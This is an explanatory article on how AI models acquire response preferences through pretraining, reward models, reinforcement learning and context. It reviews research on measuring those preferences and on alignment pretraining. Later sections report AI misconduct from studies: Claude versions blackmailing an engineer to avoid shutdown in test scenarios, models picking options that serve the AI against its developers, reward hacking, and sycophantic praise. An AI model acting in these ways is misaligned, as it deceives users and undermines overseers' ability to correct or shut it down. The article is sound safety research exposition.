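# How AI systems acquire response preferences from feedback and observed social signals

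## What is a response preference in an AI system, and how can it be measured?

An AI assistant can usually answer a request in several acceptable ways, but it gives some answers more often than others. A response preference is the system's measurable tendency to favour or reject a given output in a given situation. The term describes behaviour, in the same sense that a loaded die tends to land on six, and implies nothing about feelings.

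Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan that is seriously flawed because it assumes every customer will pay a year in advance. Suppose also that, in 100 such conversations, the assistant praises the plan in 60, mentions the flaw gently in 30 and corrects it bluntly in 10. The assistant then has a response preference for praise in that situation. Praise of this kind is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted.

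Many requests have no single correct answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of parents who ask a model to help name a child. Nobody has an objective ranking of names, so a researcher cannot count the model's errors and has to measure which acceptable answers it favours, and under what conditions.

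### How a language model arrives at a response

Most current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

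In a simplified example, the assistant can begin its reply about the business plan with only three words, "Great", "Interesting" and "Unfortunately", which have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3. The softmax raises e to each score, giving 7.39, 4.48 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum, 13.22, to get probabilities of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10. The software draws one word at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. It can also divide the scores by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Great" rises from 0.56 to 0.71, and at zero the software always takes the word with the highest score.

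The probability of a whole response y, given the preceding text x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A reply's probability falls quickly with length because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token reply has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-token reply about one in a million. Any particular wording of praise is therefore unlikely, so a preference for praise depends on the total probability of all the replies that count as praise. Researchers call the rule that assigns these probabilities the model's policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and refers to the rule by which any agent chooses its next action or response.

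### How developers train an assistant

Training usually begins with text prediction. The training procedure runs the network on a very large collection of text and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its scores, to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Given a business plan, it might write another page of the plan or an investor's letter about it.

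Developers then train the base model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, they train it on judgments of its own responses. Both stages are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. The judgments enter training as a reward, a number that makes a behaviour more or less likely in future. Blumer and colleagues list several sources of training signals, including human ratings, answers written by experts, ratings by other models, and automatic checks such as software tests or formal proofs. Because people cannot rate every response, developers often train a second network, the reward model, on human or AI judgments and use its scores as the reward.

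### Weights and context

A change in context can change a system's responses even when its weights stay the same. The context is the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any instructions from the company that runs the service. If the user adds "be brutally honest" to the request, blunt corrections become more probable in that conversation. In a new conversation without that line, the old probabilities return. A change made by fine-tuning carries over to new conversations because it is stored in the weights. Some services save notes about a user and insert them into later contexts, which can make a preference produced by the context look like one the model has learned permanently.

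Experiments at the Center for AI Safety show that a model's measured preferences can shift when either its context or its weights change. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed only the context by putting a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before questions about which of two outcomes the model preferred. The rankings for a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. In a separate experiment, the same researchers changed the weights of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on 10,196 questions, with vote shares from a simulated citizens' assembly as the target probabilities. This reduced the model's measured political bias, and the effect carried over to scenarios outside the training questions.

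### Where a preference can come from

The assistant that praises the flawed plan may have acquired the habit from several sources. It may have an initial bias, a leaning present before a given stage of feedback or social learning began, because the base model's training text contains many polite replies to ambitious people. Reward may have strengthened the habit, and so may people's ratings, comparisons and corrections. These two influences overlap in practice because developers often convert such feedback into reward. The assistant may also have observed social signals from other agents. A social signal is anything another agent does that carries information about what it approves of, chooses or values. If the assistant works alongside other systems that praise the plan, their words enter its context and may later enter its training data.

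Researchers cannot tell from a count of 60 praising replies in 100 which of these sources produced the habit. To find out, they have to measure the same system before and after the suspected influence, using a measure that does not shift for other reasons.

### Reading the probabilities

In the most direct method, a researcher writes a praising reply, a gentle one and a blunt one, and uses the formula above to compute the model's probability of producing each. This requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. The method also uses a single wording to represent each class of reply, and it favours short replies because every added token lowers the product of these probabilities.

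As a shortcut, many researchers ask a multiple-choice question and look only at the probability of the first token, "A" or "B". This can be badly misleading for models fine-tuned as assistants, which may open with some other phrase and then write a different answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2 by first token and 50.8 by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2 and 53.6. Because MMLU questions have correct answers, these scores show how far the two methods diverge but do not measure preferences. *My Answer is C* (2024) also reports a heavy mismatch and raises particular doubts about using the first token for sensitive questions, which a model is likely to refuse. It tested only first tokens, so it does not show how well the probability of a complete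 reply would work.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to write a probability for each option in a set, such as 300 American airports a traveller might fly to. The most probable destinations stopped changing after a few repetitions. But stating a probability is a different response from choosing an option, so a model that writes "30 per cent" for Chicago may not choose Chicago in 30 of 100 conversations.

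### Asking for a choice, many times over

A forced choice presents two options and requires the system to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and asked most questions ten times. To turn the choices into a scale they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each option an average utility μ and a variance σ², and it predicts the probability of choosing x over y as

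P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gentle reply to the business plan has a utility of 1.0, the praising reply 0.4, and each a variance of 0.5, the difference of 0.6 divided by 1 gives Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. The assistant should then pick the gentle reply in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Where one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking. In the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

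A well-known weakness of the method is that the order of the options can affect the model's choice. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever baby name came first in 82 per cent of comparisons. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. If a model always answers "A", the average is 50–50, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They have some evidence for this. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Treating "always A" as a tie also improved the fit of their utilities.

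Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, argue that averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options cannot distinguish indifference from a failure to engage with the question. A model that always picks the first option would also average 50–50. The researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas and counted how often each model chose the same letter in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 61 per cent of the dilemmas in a command-line client, 39 per cent through direct access and 22 per cent with reasoning switched on. An index of how one-sided its choices were, from 0 to 1, was 0.34 in the client, 0.66 through direct access and 0.64 with reasoning. Won and colleagues do not claim that reasoning reveals the true preference, and reasoning could itself create a new leaning. Even so, their results show that a 50–50 average cannot be interpreted without checking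 how often the model chose the same letter in both orders.

A forced choice measures which description of a reply a system picks, which may differ from what the system does when it writes freely. An assistant may pick "mention the flaw" as the better reply, then praise the plan when it writes its own. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) partly addresses this problem by pairing a direct question about principles with a concrete scenario in which each option represents one of them, but the scenario also ends in a forced choice.

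### Scores from a reward model

A researcher can also have a reward model score the three replies and compare the results, which is quick and works on complete responses. However, the scores reflect the reward model's preferences rather than the assistant's. A reward model may score the blunt correction highest even though the assistant hardly ever writes one. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values.

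In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert writes that preference modelling at best compresses many dimensions into one scalar. The blunt reply may be the most accurate and the least kind, but its score does not show how accuracy was weighed against kindness. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, and that the visual display of the options affects their choices. A reward model trained on such labels learns these influences along with the judgments.

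### Are measured preferences artefacts of wording?

A preference that disappears when the question changes slightly may come from how the question was asked rather than from the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise this objection to studies of the cultural values of language models in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five leading models 180 opinion questions, varying only whether the answer scale ran upwards or downwards and whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the option. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the human survey. In a second test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

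Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, which forced it to choose a side. Its answers ranked the countries, as in the earlier work. When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how the question is asked.

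The objection also applies to studies of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on different mixtures of opinion texts and reports that reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction of the measured effect. A researcher who used only one order could conclude that training had made a model more favorable to a view when the other order indicated the opposite.

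Several studies have since varied the prompts, and they support a narrower version of the objection. Mazeika and colleagues had already repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions, with other option labels and inside long software logs, and the utilities correlated strongly across these changes. None of these checks offered a neutral answer, so they do not address the point about the midpoint. Blumer and colleagues wrote 50 paraphrases of one question and ran 20,000 comparisons in each set. Some preferences were clear on average; for example, five models chose the larger of two numbers 70 to 79 per cent of the time. Yet wording strengthened or weakened every preference they examined for this effect, by more than chance would explain, and reversed some. The question "which one would you put first?" led a model to pick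 the option that came first in the alphabet, but for most paraphrases they found no obvious reason for the effect.

The effect of prompt wording depends on the kind of task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected answers to a questionnaire about values, while decisions in concrete scenarios stayed highly stable. In Huang and colleagues' data, the choice of model changed the stated distributions more than the prompt did. Llama models of different sizes differed by 0.36 to 0.50 on a distance measure where zero means identical distributions, and changing the prompt moved a distribution by 0.13 to 0.33.

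Changing the task a model is given can shift its preferences more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. On Llama-3.3-70B, paraphrasing produced a significant shift in 10 per cent of the tested combinations, while changing the task did so in 37 per cent. They also repeated a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' utility study on five models. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. The no-task setting, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was among those that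 differed most from the rest. Models also differ in how much framing affects their choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines choices between sooner and later rewards in 30 models. Across eight framings, some models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and others barely at all.

A response preference belongs to a system in a particular situation, which includes the wording of the question. The evidence goes against both a single fixed preference that any question would reveal and pure noise. GPT-4o's two results are therefore consistent, since it ranks countries when forced to choose but declines when allowed to, and declining may itself be a product of training. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices because standard training teaches models to hedge when asked for a value judgment,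 but it also calls for stability checks and pooling many comparisons. For the business plan, a careful study would vary both the plan and the wording of the user's request, collect freely written replies as well as choices with the options in both orders, and run the same set of tests before and after training.

### Preferences and values

Even a stable preference may tell us little about values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out too much to represent what people care about. People construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or cruelty, which both describe and evaluate an act, and a ranking of options omits those reasons. A utility scale also requires that every value can be traded against every other, but a person may have no common measure for kindness and candour. Tan and colleagues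 also cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that observed behaviour cannot rule out that a person is acting against their own preferences, even if we favour simple explanations.

These arguments concern people, but the same choice can have different grounds in machines too. An assistant may mention the flaw in the business plan because training rewarded accuracy, or because training rewarded long replies and criticism adds length. Either kind of training could produce the same 30 gentle corrections in 100 conversations. The two assistants would behave differently on a plan without a flaw, where the one trained towards length might find something to criticise anyway.

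## What does a system favour before it receives any feedback?

A base model favours some responses over others before anyone has rated its output, because it was trained to predict text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives a penalty for each token, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that people in the training text who reply to an ambitious business plan praise it 60 times in 100 and criticise it 40 times. A network that gives praise a probability of 0.6 receives an average penalty of 0.673. The average would be 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.984 at 0.9. The penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the network towards the same 60–40 split.

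That ratio is an unplanned result of which websites and books the developers collected and who happened to write them. It also varies with context, because the network learns one set of frequencies for replies on an investors' forum and another for letters between friends. When a prompt introduces the writer as an AI assistant, the model draws on whatever its training text suggests about how such an assistant would talk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, describes this as role play in a theory it calls the *persona selection model*. In this theory, before any further training, the language model simulates what a human-like "Assistant" character would reply, which it can do because pretraining taught it to imitate many kinds of people.

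### Reward models start with leanings too

To make a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and fine-tune the result. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) warned that problems in the design and training of the language model therefore also apply to the reward model, and asked how the choice of language model affects the scores.

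*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. It extends exhaustive token search, a method Christian and other researchers introduced in 2025, in which a reward model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to a question. The 2025 study applied the method to ten openly available reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The choice of underlying language model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked the tokens. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based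 model to variants of "Freedom".

For the 2026 study, the researchers gave the same ten reward models, four Gemma-based and six Llama-based, 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Because each answer needs a separate pass through the network, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, the forming and keeping of relationships ("family", "friendship"). On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply gave certain words high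 scores would rank them high on both kinds of question.

The second dictionary covers moral concepts, and its results are less consistent. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction on both kinds of question, so those scores may partly reflect a general preference for the words rather than a judgment that the things they name are good.

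The contrast between "freedom" and "love" is also relative, since both groups of models had more communion tokens than agency tokens among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The ten reward models differed in size as well as starting point. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same contrast in the language models themselves, using small versions of each, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They computed the probability of 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the 54 questions. The contrast appeared both in the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and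 in the purely pretrained versions, which had received no human judgments.

They then compared the instruction-tuned versions across all of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two vocabularies share. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the difference log q − log p is positive where Llama favours the token. That difference can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

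score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 scores 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a much larger log difference, 13.8, but scores only 0.000007. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

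For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly widened as the models grew.

### How much preference data it takes

To see whether feedback removes the contrast, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and data. Each training example was a pair of responses, one of which a judge had preferred. In one run they used about 77,000 pairs and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few copies, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.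 The changes in scores for individual words were consistent with feedback moving both models towards a common standard. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate dataset. The amount of data mattered much more than its source. The researchers estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the contrast, but this figure is rough because only their largest run was that size. It also does not hold for every starting model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two had not closed after 100,000 pairs. In the 77,000-pair run, the gap seemed, if anything,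 to widen. Other developers' reward models still showed a large Llama–Gemma gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write text and may also preserve its preferences.

Christian and colleagues list several limits. One-word answers restrict the questions one can ask, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in near-optimal answers several tokens long. The study covers few model families and focuses on two dimensions of value, and removing bias along many dimensions at once might take more data. The training runs used only models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The experiments measured scores without training an assistant on them, so the size of the effect on an assistant's replies is unknown. An assistant's starting model can also influence the result in a second way, because developers usually add a penalty during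 training if the assistant's probabilities move far from their original values.

### The same persistence in assistants

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed assistants through feedback training and found a similar pattern. They used short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks an expert how it tasted. The model chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". To interpret the choices, the researchers fitted a formula from research on human politeness, in which the probability of a phrase is proportional to

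exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation])

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating from the phrase, and kindness is the rating the listener would expect after hearing it. Presentation measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase.

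This simplified example leaves out presentation and sets α to 4. A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" infers one star with probability 0.37 and expects 2.0 stars on average. Information is the logarithm of the probability of one star, which is −0.22 for "terrible" and −1.0 for "not amazing". A speaker who weights information at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3 chooses "terrible" over "not amazing" 77 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this falls to 34 per cent. Murthy and colleagues could estimate a model's weights by working backwards from its choices.

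The eight training configurations combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. A dataset of AI-written ratings that stressed truthfulness produced a higher weight on information than Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Yet Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama under both datasets and both methods.

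The one exception was the formula's estimate of how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with scores from a reward model, this estimate was near 0.7 for all four combinations of starting model and dataset. Training directly on the preference pairs moved Qwen almost to 1, while Llama stayed lower. So a feedback method can make different starting models converge on at least one measure. The reward model, ArmoRM, was one of the Llama-based models in Christian and colleagues' sample.

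Murthy and colleagues trained the models for only one pass through each dataset, and longer training might have moved them further. Both models had already gone through their developers' instruction training, so the lasting difference between them may come partly from that stage and not from pretraining alone.

### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on deception. If a model answers as it predicts an AI assistant would, those descriptions could influence its conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. They removed most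 discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Choosing the option that serves the AI against its developers counted as misaligned. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. The remaining 1,503, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

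| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect, which carries over to unfamiliar questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent may only mean that the model lost a slight leaning towards the aligned option. The rise also did not carry over to the textbook questions. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent after the researchers removed most text about AI is better evidence that ordinary web text contributes to misaligned choices.

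Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model pretrained on unaltered text. But the model pretrained on extra accounts of bad behaviour now also did better than the model with unaltered text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A leaning from pretraining can thus affect the final result, but not always in the same direction. Adding the documents throughout pretraining gave a final rate of 13.2 per cent, only slightly lower than the 15.2 per cent from adding them only in a short extra stage at the end.

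These models are small and answered two-option questions, with one training run for each condition. The further training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks, which leading companies now commonly use. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, a different problem from the one the questions measured.

Anthropic has reported related results on its own, larger models. In fictional test scenarios, earlier versions of Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether reward had accidentally encouraged this, and concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. That training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model acted on its own with software tools, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. Consistent with this explanation,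 Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a base model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and they show that text can change the behaviour, but they do not establish that science fiction caused it, which Kutasov and colleagues consider the most likely origin.

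### How easily later training overrides it

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the effects of such documents much more fragile. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-allocation charter, and others on as many tokens about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on the charter documents and chose profit 92 per cent of the time after training on the profit documents.

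Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent and profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent. The other 98 per cent of the examples did not help distinguish the motives, so the 164 were the only direct evidence in that stage about which one to follow. This makes their large effect less surprising. The model that now chose profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation.

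*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between a model's statements and its behaviour. Models that learn to reward hack, meaning they exploit flaws in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task properly, can begin to misbehave more widely. Training on documents made a model much more likely to state that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning, but did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

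The type of later training also matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, and the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made only 8 percentage points of difference and all models leaned towards profit. They cite an OpenAI study of March 2026 in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training on reasoning. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and acknowledge that companies may have better methods than the published ones.

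### Does feedback only select among existing leanings?

Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the persistence of early leanings. The forum post *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* summarises the persona selection model as the view that a language model learns many characters and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant. On a strict reading, feedback could strengthen or weaken an existing leaning but could not produce a new one.

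*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on example conversations set the positions that models took on topics such as abortion. Later training on two popular preference datasets barely moved those positions, whichever of three methods the researchers used. This stability is therefore not evidence that the positions were fixed before fine-tuning.

Baines and colleagues' control models are harder to reconcile with the strict reading. They were trained on unrelated documents instead of the charter, which exists only in the invented world, yet they fully learned its five demonstrated rules from examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed two further rules, which the examples never demonstrated, 19 per cent of the time without the charter documents and 53 per cent with them. The earlier text therefore mattered most for rules that later training did not demonstrate. A defender of the theory could reply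 that the models already knew of characters who follow rules, and that the examples selected one of them. But if that counts as selection, so would almost any result of training, and the theory would predict little about which leanings survive.

The training method also affects how far later training can move a leaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes an experiment on eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers to political questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of training on example answers brought all eleven to an even split when the new examples were roughly balanced. Training on preference pairs kept more of the original leaning, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even split. When the training included a form of reinforcement learning that compares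 several of the model's own answers, some versions did not reach an even split with any mixture of examples. Fine-tuning had created these leanings, so the experiment does not measure how firmly pretraining fixes them.

The researchers' explanation for the weakness of the reinforcement learning would apply to any strong initial bias. The method learns from differences in reward among answers the model produces, so it cannot strengthen an answer the model has not yet given. An answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once in eight attempts 57 per cent of the time, but one with a probability of 0.001 does so less than 1 per cent of the time.

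## How does reward make one response more likely than another?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own replies. The training software samples a reply using the model's current probabilities and obtains a reward for it. It then adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely if the reward was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. Researchers call this a policy-gradient method. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the average reward fastest.

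### A single update

Suppose the assistant initially praises the flawed business plan with probability 0.60, mentions the flaw gently with probability 0.30 and corrects it bluntly with probability 0.10. Developers usually derive rewards from human judgments, and here the rewards for the three replies are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The average reward is then 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2, or 0.5. This average can serve as the baseline against which the software compares each reply's reward.

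In symbols, one update is

θ ← θ + η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights and π(y | x) for the model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x. The last term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The software multiplies it by the advantage, which is the reward r minus the baseline b, and by a small learning rate η. The update makes the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

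If the software draws the blunt correction, the advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives a step of 0.15. In a toy model with one adjustable score for each reply, the update adds 0.15 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.135 to the score for the blunt correction. It subtracts 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 from the score for praise and 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 from the score for the gentle mention. After the softmax, the probability of the blunt correction rises from 0.10 to 0.121, while praise falls from 0.60 to 0.577 and the gentle mention rises from 0.30 to 0.302. If the software had drawn praise instead, the advantage would have been −0.5 and the probability of praise would have fallen to 0.592.

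The model's initial bias determines how often each reply comes up, which affects how quickly its score changes. On average, each draw changes a reply's score by the learning rate times the reply's probability times its advantage. This is 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.015 for the gentle mention and 0.1 × 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.015 for the blunt correction. The two scores rise equally fast at first because the blunt correction has three times the advantage but comes up a third as often.

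Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and makes them less noisy. Without a baseline, if every reward were 10 points higher, each update would strongly raise the probability of whichever reply the software drew, including praise. The effect of the differences between rewards would become clear only after a great many draws.

In a real model, a single reward often covers a whole reply, so a high reward raises the probability of every token in it, including words that had nothing to do with the reward. Accidental associations tend to average out over many batches, but if highly rewarded blunt corrections regularly open with "Unfortunately", that opening becomes more likely too.

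Most of the reasoning experiments described below used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight replies to the business plan include five of praise, two gentle mentions and one blunt correction, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantage is −0.71 for praise, 0.71 for a gentle mention and 2.12 for the blunt correction. If all eight replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

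GRPO also uses clipping, a limit taken from an older method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training may take several steps on the same batch of replies. Once those steps have changed a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, clipping stops the batch from pushing it further in that direction.

### Where training settles with a KL penalty

With nothing to hold them back, the updates would continue until the assistant almost always gave the blunt correction. Developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. Training then tries to maximise

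average reward − β × KL divergence

where beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. At the best balance, the quantity r − β × log(new / old) is the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Rearranging this condition gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all replies makes the results add up to 1. For the business plan at a beta of 1, the three products are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column of the table.

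| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Final, beta 1 | Final, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Gentle mention | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Blunt correction | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

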